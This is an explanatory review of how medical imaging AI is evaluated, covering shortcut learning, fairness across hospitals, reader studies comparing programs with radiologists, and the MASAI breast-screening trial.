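Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other. Many questions described the patient, so a doctor might also have answered some without the image. The researchers therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the images and 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 20%, so without the images GPT-5 kept about 38% of its advantage over guessing.

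GPT-5 relied partly on the answer options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%. The model may have learned which options tend to be right when they appear together, or memorised some of the questions. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, which is the better behaviour for a medical system.

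Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six widely used tests, three of them medical. Four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The researchers also trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions without giving it any X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that a high score on that test doesn't prove skill at reading X-rays.

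The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates the models' ability to answer without the images. One of the six tests consisted of yes-or-no questions. A model that gets 75% of such questions right with the images would still get about 50% right by guessing at random, which is two-thirds of its original accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a microscopy test, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Lucky guesses explain some of this, because with five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). The researchers say that the remaining scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

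Other models vary in how much their scores drop without the real images. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that small models scored 6.9 to 19.6 percentage points lower when they answered medical questions without images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found no clear difference between four other models' scores with real images and with blank ones, though it used only 100 questions from each of four tests.

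Removing the image shows how well a model can do without it. To find out whether the model uses the image when it has one, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the right answer was the opposite. They tested eight open-weight systems, meaning ones that anyone can download, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions:

- LLaVA-Med-7B never changed a correct answer, because it answered "yes" to everything.
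- Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers. They changed only 18–26% when the new X-ray had the same right answer as the old one, so they were using the image, but not very reliably.
- A language model that received no images was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the five vision-language models.

The best vision-language model scored 10.4 points higher in balanced accuracy than the text-only model on questions that required the image. Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a separate set of 200 cases, while the systems scored 50.0–73.0%. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which may use X-rays better.

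### Race and fairness at new hospitals

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of a 2022 paper by Gichoya and colleagues, reported that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states that they do this far better than radiologists. A disease classifier could therefore use race as a shortcut if the disease is more common in one racial group in its training data.

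Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks to find diseases on chest X-rays from Boston. They then froze most of each network's weights and retrained the rest to predict patients' race, sex and age, to measure how much the network had learned about these attributes. Networks that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For age, the correlation between the amount encoded and the gap in how often networks declared ill patients healthy was 0.82. This doesn't prove that any particular network used age as a shortcut, since a network can encode information without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about information on hospitals and scanners.

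Training methods designed to remove these shortcuts could greatly reduce the gaps on new X-rays from Boston with little loss of AUC, though they sometimes worsened calibration. But a network that was fair in Boston was not necessarily fair elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness at other hospitals was negative for five and only weakly positive for three more. A high AUC in Boston carried over to other hospitals much more consistently.

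One network trained on X-rays from Stanford was almost equally likely to misclassify ill men and ill women as healthy. On X-rays from Boston, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men. Yang and colleagues found that the networks that encoded the least about patients' attributes were often the fairest at new hospitals. This can help a hospital choose a system, but the hospital still needs to measure error rates by group among its own patients.

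### What audits miss

An audit can generally detect only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called "detectives", that each test for one named shortcut, such as image sharpness. They showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in one of four COVID-19 collections. The other three had clean results but could still contain shortcuts that no detective was built to detect.

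An audit can also flag a cue that the classifier doesn't use. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) gives the example of a model that relies only on the lungs. If most pneumonia patients in the audit happen to have the same side marker on their X-rays, the model's answers will correlate with the marker, even though removing it wouldn't change them.

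Researchers can check whether a classifier relied on a cue by changing the cue. *DDxBasis* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a green dot to training images so that it predicted the label, then moved it to images from other categories. The model's score fell by 25.1 points in one case and 11.5 in another. A model trained without the dots scored about the same on the altered images as before (84.9 against 84.6).

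Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, are a popular alternative. In the version DeGrave and colleagues used, a pixel's importance depends on how much it differs from the same pixel in reference images and how strongly the score responds to that difference. These maps helped the researchers notice the side markers.

A map of the image regions a classifier relied on often doesn't show what cue it used there. If the map highlights the lungs, a doctor may assume that the classifier found signs of disease in them. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so a classifier could recognise the hospital from the lungs. Sharpness is even harder to show on a map because it affects the whole image. DeGrave and colleagues used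 their maps to suggest possible shortcuts and then tested those shortcuts by editing the images, which seems the right way to use such maps.

### Telling a shortcut from a real signal

A cue that people can't see may be a trace of the scanner or a real sign of disease that radiologists haven't learned to recognise. Visibility is a poor guide to whether a cue is a real sign, because some shortcuts, such as chest drains, are visible to anyone. A better test is whether the cue still predicts the disease when the scanner, the hospital and the treatment no longer do.

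The most informative test compares ill and healthy patients who are alike in those respects. In the example with the printed mark, it would compare only X-rays that have the mark. A classifier that uses the mark would have an AUC of 0.5, while one that uses the shadow in the lungs would keep its AUC of 0.80. The pneumonia study allows a similar comparison within each hospital, where ranking by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.5. The network trained on both places still had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it had learned more than which hospital an X-ray came from.

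Some of that could still come from a different shortcut. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatient X-rays (41.1% against 32.8%). A better comparison would also match patients by department and scanner, but researchers can match patients only on factors that were recorded. Repeating the test at hospitals with different equipment and patients makes an unknown shortcut less likely but can't rule one out.

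If researchers can name the suspected cue, they can train a classifier to ignore it and then test it elsewhere. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the direction of the X-ray beam. The classifier became more accurate at other hospitals, which suggests that the direction had been a shortcut. If accuracy had fallen at every hospital, the cue would more likely have carried useful information. Shortcuts and useful information can be hard to separate. For example, hospitals may use a certain scanner for the sickest patients, so removing all traces of the scanner might also remove real signs of severe disease.

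A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains could perform well at every hospital and still miss patients in the emergency department who haven't been treated yet. Researchers therefore need to test it on images taken before anyone has acted on the diagnosis.

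## Contests between people and machines on stored images

A classifier that relies on real signs of disease may still read scans less accurately than a radiologist. Researchers compare the two in reader studies, in which both judge the same stored images. Specialist programs have outperformed radiologists in several large studies, while general-purpose models have mostly done worse than experienced radiologists.

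### How a reader study works

In a cancer study, researchers collect scans from patients whose outcomes they know. A patient counts as ill if a biopsy or an operation found cancer, and as healthy if none appeared during several years of follow-up. Radiologists from different hospitals then judge the scans without knowing the outcomes, and the machine scores the same scans. Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so a machine may outperform one or two of them only because they are less skilled than most. The analysis therefore has to allow for chance in the choice of both radiologists and patients.

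*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024) describes one of the largest such studies. Sixty-two radiologists from 20 countries read 400 MRI scans, looking for prostate cancers aggressive enough to need attention. The machine had an AUC of 0.91 on these scans, and the radiologists averaged 0.86. The researchers had decided in advance to test first whether the machine was worse than the radiologists by more than 0.05, and to test whether it was better only if it passed the first test. The machine passed both.

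An AUC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, but doctors use a single threshold when they decide what to do. Radiologists, for example, grade prostate scans from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more usually leads to a biopsy. To compare a machine with readers at that threshold, researchers adjust the machine's own threshold until its specificity matches the average reader's, then compare sensitivity. They can also match sensitivity and compare false alarms.

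*Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024) reports that 133 of the 400 men had significant cancer, and that the readers' average sensitivity was 89.4% and their specificity 57.7%. The machine found 6.8% more cancers at the same specificity, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, and raised 50.4% fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity, according to OR Manager (2024). In numbers of men, these results are roughly as follows.

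| | Cancers found, of 133 | False alarms, of 267 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 119 | 113 |
| Machine, at the readers' specificity | 127 | 113 |
| Machine, at the readers' sensitivity | 119 | 56 |

The lower two rows describe the same program at two thresholds, so a hospital could get either gain in full or part of both.

The machine led even when compared only with the 46 experts, whose average AUC of 0.869 was well below its 0.91. Unlike the machine, the readers also used extra images taken with a contrast agent, but these raised their average AUC only from 0.853 to 0.859.

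### Breast, prostate and pancreas

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) made contests of this kind widely known with *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. They compared a Google program's readings of 25,856 mammograms from Britain and 3,097 from the United States with the decisions radiologists had made in practice. TRT World reported that the program reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points in the American group and 1.2 in the British one, and reduced missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively. In a separate contest, the program beat six radiologists. Most of the images came from one type of equipment, and the American group contained an unusually large number of cancers. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because much larger studies and trials have followed.

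The prostate study also compared the machine with the reports that hospital radiologists had written when the patients were first scanned. Those radiologists had the patients' histories and could consult colleagues. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* notes that the study did not show the machine to be non-inferior to these readings, although it had beaten the readers in the study. The hospital readings may have been better than the study readings.

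Figures from a follow-up to the prostate study support this explanation. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) had 61 readers judge 360 other scans from the same collection. Without AI assistance, the readers averaged a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 46.7%. Since 122 of the 360 men had cancer, the average reader would have called about 118 scans negative, while the hospital radiologists had originally called 171 negative. If the radiologists had only matched the readers' specificity, they would have missed about 60 of the 122 cancers, which is very unlikely.

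The known outcomes favour the hospital readings somewhat, because those readings decided which men had a biopsy and where the needle went. A cancer that the hospital radiologist overlooked was therefore less likely to be recorded as one. Three or more years of follow-up reduce this problem but don't remove it. The same caution applies to *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, which counted patients with a negative scan and no biopsy as healthy. It reports an AUC of 0.91 for a commercial program at six British sites and 0.95 for the original radiologists, who had the support of a clinical team. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, where every man had a biopsy, the AUCs of the routine readings and the program were not clearly different (0.763 and 0.739). However, 86.5% of those men had significant cancer, so they were not typical of men having a first scan.

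The 2025 follow-up mainly tested whether the machine helps readers. Each reader judged every assigned scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the machine's output and once without. The readers' average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916 with the machine's help, but the machine alone scored 0.947. Readers changed 8% of their judgements from negative to positive and 9% from positive to negative, yet the average reader made only about three more correct detections and ten fewer false alarms. Some of these changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because nobody read the same scan twice under the same conditions. A smaller study of six readers, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, found no significant benefit from a different program.

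A 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, simulated dividing the original 400 scans between the machine and radiologists. The simulation used the machine's result for the 195 cases in which its score was very high or very low, and the radiologists' recorded judgements for the rest. Specificity rose from 57.7% to 69.2%, and sensitivity hardly changed (89.0% against 89.4%). The result is promising, but the simulation assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining cases just as they did when the easy ones were mixed in.

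All three studies used scans from the same few hospitals in the Netherlands and Norway. A newer prostate program, SCARLET-1, was tested more broadly, on 1,974 patients from 12 countries. According to *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026), the program agreed with the standard diagnosis in 83.0–87.9% of patients, depending on the group, and met the researchers' target for matching an average radiologist. But its AUC was below 0.80 at 28% of the 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 32%. With about 79 patients per site, and fewer with cancer, some of this spread is probably due to chance. Image quality is a more convincing cause, since the AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on poor ones.

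The study of pancreatic cancer on CT had a similar design to the first prostate study. On the scans that both the program and the radiologists read, the program had an AUC of 0.92, and the 68 radiologists averaged 0.88. This is good evidence that such programs can succeed on organs other than the prostate.

### General models on radiology cases

A specialist detector answers one question, and its developers may have trained it on thousands of scans with known outcomes. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave general models a broader task. They collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. Radiologists, trainees and models had to name the diagnosis, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

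The four qualified radiologists averaged 83% accuracy. GPT-5 was the best model at 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. The cases were deliberately hard, so these figures are not error rates for everyday scans. The test also did not include specialist detectors, which could not have taken it.

Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface, and an average of 57% over three runs in a more intensive mode. They compared this with 45% for the trainees, but that figure is doubtful. The original paper gives the trainees' accuracy as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and no mix of these can average 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average 56%, which is above the model's first score and about level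 with its second. This discrepancy does not change the comparison with qualified radiologists, who scored far higher than the model.

A second version of the test has 200 cases and also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 16 models, with 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and its accuracy was close to the radiologists'.

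The scoring rewards knowing when to stop. If an answer is right with probability p and the stake is c points, its expected score is

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1),

so answering pays only when p is above one half. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 100 easier cases and 30% of 100 harder ones, and the stake is 10 points. If it answers everything with full confidence, it scores about 400. If it recognises the harder cases and declines them, it scores about 800 with the same medical knowledge. The Decoder reports that several models would have done much better by declining more often, and that medical and open-weight models attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

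Other evidence suggests that the main difficulty is finding the abnormality rather than using the software. *ABRA* (2026) tested ten general models as agents that operate a radiology viewer. Their success rates at marking the scan ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 when they were given the correct findings to enter, but from 0.00 to 0.25 when they had to find the abnormalities themselves.

### Matching faces

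In face matching, a person or program decides whether two photographs show the same individual. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 20 pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult. Professional examiners could use their usual tools and had three months to finish. "Super-recognisers" are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The table gives the median AUC of four groups of people and the AUC of the four algorithms, all neural networks.

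| People | AUC | Algorithm, by year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 | 2017, best | 0.96 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 2017, other | 0.85 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 | 2015 | 0.68 |

The algorithms went from the level of students to the level of examiners in about two years. The best algorithm's narrow lead over the examiners is much less certain, because only eight of the pairs showed different people. If an algorithm rated one of those eight more alike than every pair showing the same person, its AUC would fall by 0.125. The examiners did better than the students partly because they had more time, as the students had only 30 seconds per pair.

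When the researchers averaged one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's, the median AUC was 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. The examiners and the algorithm evidently had trouble with different pairs. But each question involved only two photographs, whereas a police search may compare one face with millions, so even a very accurate algorithm has many chances to pick the wrong person.

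### Detecting AI-generated images

People are poor at telling real photographs from AI-made ones. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by some 12,500 players of an online game. The players were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, report that the company's detector was right more than 95% of the time.

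The contest was closer in Kim and colleagues' study of 198 portraits, where Claude Fable 5 and adults in their twenties had almost equal balanced accuracy. That study compared people with general models, whereas Microsoft's program is a specialist detector. The human scores, 62% and 88.5%, also show how much results depend on the choice of images and participants, so no single figure could describe how well people detect AI-made images.

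Dedicated detectors can depend on faint traces left by particular generators. An image online may come from an unfamiliar generator, and people often crop, resize or compress images before posting them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected real and fake material that had circulated online in 2024. Openly available image detectors had an AUC 45% lower on this material than on earlier test sets. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so theirs was at most 0.55, barely better than guessing. Commercial detectors and open detectors trained further on the new material did better, but the researchers judged that both still fell short of forensic analysts.

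Microsoft's result is therefore weak evidence about images from other sources. An analyst can also check where a picture first appeared and whether the event it shows took place. These checks may be more useful than a better detector when a new image generator comes out.

### Predicting what has not happened yet

Machines often can't be compared with specialists on prediction tasks, because no specialist claims to be able to do them. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. It distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, while eye doctors do little better than guess. The photographs evidently contain information that doctors had not learned to use.

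The same approach predicted heart attacks, strokes and other major events within five years with an AUC of 0.70. A standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age, sex, blood pressure and smoking scored slightly higher, at 0.72. The network could also estimate most of those facts from the photograph, so it may have predicted heart disease largely by estimating the patient's age. That would be useful where nobody has recorded the patient's details, but it would add little in a clinic that has them.

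For cancer risk, researchers often use the C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for time. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who fell ill sooner had the higher risk score. In *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2022) tested a program called Mirai on mammograms from seven hospitals in five countries. Its C-index for cancer within five years ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

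Part of that success was detection, because some of the women already had a cancer that was visible on the mammogram, and finding it counts as a correct prediction. *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model for 5-year Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (Arasu, Habel and colleagues, 2023) used only mammograms on which radiologists had seen no cancer. Mirai's AUC over five years was 0.67, higher than the 0.61 of an existing risk calculator based on facts such as age and family history. An AUC of 0.67 is still too low to tell most women with any confidence whether they will develop cancer. Mirai is more useful for deciding whom to invite for extra screening.

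Lung cancer prediction follows the same pattern. *Sybil* (Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that estimates risk over six years from one low-dose CT scan. On scans from a large American screening trial, its AUC was 0.92 for cancer within one year, and its C-index was 0.75 over all six years. A cancer diagnosed within months may already be visible on the scan as a small growth, but one that appears after five years probably isn't.

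On scans from the same trial, a newer program, *Pillar-0* (2025), had a C-index 3.0 points higher than Sybil's (a perfect score is 100). Its C-index was 5.9 points higher at an American hospital and 1.9 points higher at another hospital. The improvement on all three sets of scans is encouraging, but the program's developers made the measurements themselves.

### Why machines win where they do

Machines have done best where their training labels came from outcomes. A program trained to copy radiologists' reports learns their mistakes along with their skill. One trained on biopsy results or years of follow-up can learn from cancers that every radiologist missed. Connie Lehman, then head of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital, made this point to TRT World about older mammography software. Developers had trained it to find what radiologists could already see, and it had not improved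 results in practice. Outcomes are imperfect labels too, since they depend on who had a biopsy, but they are usually better than radiologists' opinions.

Machines can also combine many weak cues. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in ill and healthy patients, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the gap between the two average scores in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A cue with a gap of 0.5 is nearly useless alone, with an AUC of 0.64. But if 16 such cues are independent, adding them up gives a gap of 0.5 × √16 = 2, and the AUC rises to 0.92. A person who managed to use only four of them would reach 0.76. Real cues overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but this helps explain how a program can find sex in a photograph of the eye when no single feature reveals it.

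A third advantage is consistency. A specialist detector normally gives the same score every time for the same file, whereas a radiologist may grade the same scan differently on a second reading. If random variation between readings were as large as the natural spread of scores within each group, it would reduce an AUC of 0.92 to 0.84. Many language-based models lack this advantage. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored between 26 and 30 points in the three runs on the 50 difficult radiology cases. Consistency also does not protect a detector against changes in the image, such as those caused by a different scanner.

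Psychologists had reached similar conclusions long before neural networks could read scans. Meehl (1954), in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6–16%.

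Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus model of man*, found evidence that consistency accounts for some of this. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's own diagnoses, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician. It weighted the evidence roughly as the clinician did, but the same way every time. A similar effect may have helped Liu and colleagues' classifiers, since they were more accurate than the human labels they were trained on.

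The rules in the older studies combined facts that people had already collected, such as test scores and ages. A vision system must first extract its facts from the pixels, and the general models in the viewer tests failed to do this. The older studies make it reasonable to expect a machine to beat experts once it can extract the relevant cues, but they give no reason to think that a particular model can extract them.

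Meehl also described an exception, which psychologists call the broken-leg case. A rule may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A radiologist who knows about a patient's recent operation may have a similar advantage over a detector that receives only the scan. But experts can see too many exceptions, which may be why they lost so many of the contests in which they had extra information.

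### How the design affects the score

Reader studies contain a much higher proportion of disease than screening does. About a third of the men in the prostate studies had significant cancer, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 women in a typical breast screening round have cancer. Researchers enrich their samples with cancers because an unselected sample would need many thousands of readings to include enough of them. The proportion of cancers alone doesn't change a machine's sensitivity, but it can change how people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An enriched study may therefore make readers seem more vigilant than they are at work.

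Other features of these studies make people look worse. The readers in the prostate studies knew each man's age, blood test result and prostate volume, but they could not ask a colleague for advice and worked through a website instead of their usual software. Their false alarms would not lead to unnecessary biopsies, which may be why they flagged about half of the men without significant cancer. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, found that nine radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than in an experiment.

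These biases work in opposite directions, and their net effect probably differs between tasks. In prostate MRI, the hospital readings seem to have been clearly better than the laboratory ones, so "better than 62 radiologists" applies only to radiologists in that experiment. The result is still meaningful, because the readers were competent and the machine had no patient history either.

The choice of images can also favor the machine. The prostate researchers excluded men with earlier treatment and scans with severe defects, which a working hospital cannot do. In the 2025 follow-up, 84% of the scans came from one manufacturer's scanners. A program may also have relied on a shortcut present throughout the stored collection, and every reader study on that collection would then overestimate its accuracy.

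Developers whose programs lose have little reason to publish the result, which further biases the record. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised comparisons. In 61 of them, the abstract described the machine as at least as good as clinicians, but the median study had only four experts, and only nine studies were prospective. *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* also reports that most of the prostate studies it reviewed were small and used patients from a single centre.

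Selecting the best result can make a program appear to beat radiologists even when no program is better than they are. Suppose 20 teams each test a program that is exactly as accurate as radiologists, and chance moves each measured AUC by about 0.02. The highest of the 20 AUCs would typically be almost 0.04 above the radiologists' AUC. If only that team published, readers of its paper could not tell whether the difference came from chance or from a better program.

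Some published results are unfavourable to the machines. In *AI comes under scrutiny in Swedish prostate MRI study*, Ward reported that a program had lower specificity than radiologists, even though its developers had trained it on a screening population. The PI-CAI researchers registered their study and fixed its analysis in advance, and they published the comparison with hospital readings, which the machine did not outperform. Their results deserve more weight than those of a small study by a program's own developers. However, studies on stored images cannot measure what happens to patients when doctors act on a machine's advice. That requires a trial such as MASAI, the large Swedish study of breast screening.

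## Trials of people working with the machine

A randomised trial is the best way to find out what happens when hospital staff use a program on real patients. Researchers assign patients by chance to be examined with or without the program. The two groups should then be alike in age, health and everything else, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, using the program is the likely cause.

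### How the MASAI trial worked

The MASAI trial enrolled 105,934 women at four breast screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, as in most of Europe. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-step procedure that gives a second reading only to the mammograms most likely to show a cancer.

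1. After each woman's mammogram, software assigned her at random to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Neither she nor the person who took the images knew which.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region.
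4. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images without the marks before turning them on.
5. The radiologists decided whom to recall for more tests. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the program was obviously wrong, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

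The scores sorted the women well by risk of cancer. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, about 7% of those in the AI group had a score of 10, and these women had 208 of the 244 cancers found by screening in that group. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms they read.

The table gives the results for the whole trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the readings, recalls and cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the last three rows, with its rates of interval cancer converted into numbers of women. An interval cancer is one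 diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next screening is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
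| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved. Readings of high-risk mammograms may take longer than average, so the saving in hours could be smaller than 44%.

### What the trial proved about interval cancers

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, and some are cancers the radiologists missed. Since most women in the AI group had only one human reader, the researchers' first concern was that more cancers would be missed. They decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. This is called a non-inferiority test because it checks whether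 a new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority because the upper end of the interval was below the limit of 1.20.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial did not prove that the program reduces them. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

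The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but it needs some interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomly assigned groups of equal size should contain about the same number of women with cancer. Part of this gap may be chance, and the rest probably consists of cancers that would otherwise have been found more than two years later, or never.

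Finding a dangerous cancer years earlier could save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her (overdiagnosis) leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. There were also 23 more in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue. About half of these were of the highest grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. These results are encouraging, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

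### Why the result belongs to the workflow

MASAI compared two ways of organising the work, so it does not show how accurate Transpara is by itself. Radiologists read every mammogram and made every decision to recall. Lång and colleagues also expected the risk scores to influence the radiologists and designed the procedure to use this, hoping that low scores would reduce false alarms and high scores would make radiologists search harder. These effects are plausible because people miss fewer targets when targets are common, and screening found cancer in about 1 in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about 1 in 160 in the whole AI group.

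The radiologists could therefore have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because the scores affected their attention, or both. The trial cannot separate these effects. It also took place at one reading centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one version of the program.

A hospital that changed MASAI's workflow would need new evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of stored three-dimensional mammograms, which estimated that a program could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Giving every woman one reader instead of two would reduce reading by 50%, so a 70% reduction means that many of the scans would go unread by radiologists. MASAI provides no direct evidence about screening without a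 human reader.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares MASAI with two other prospective studies, neither randomised. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and a program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the program alone found 2% fewer; both results were non-inferior. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with a program's help and 5.01 without it. The review calculates an average for the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

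### Trials of other kinds of imaging

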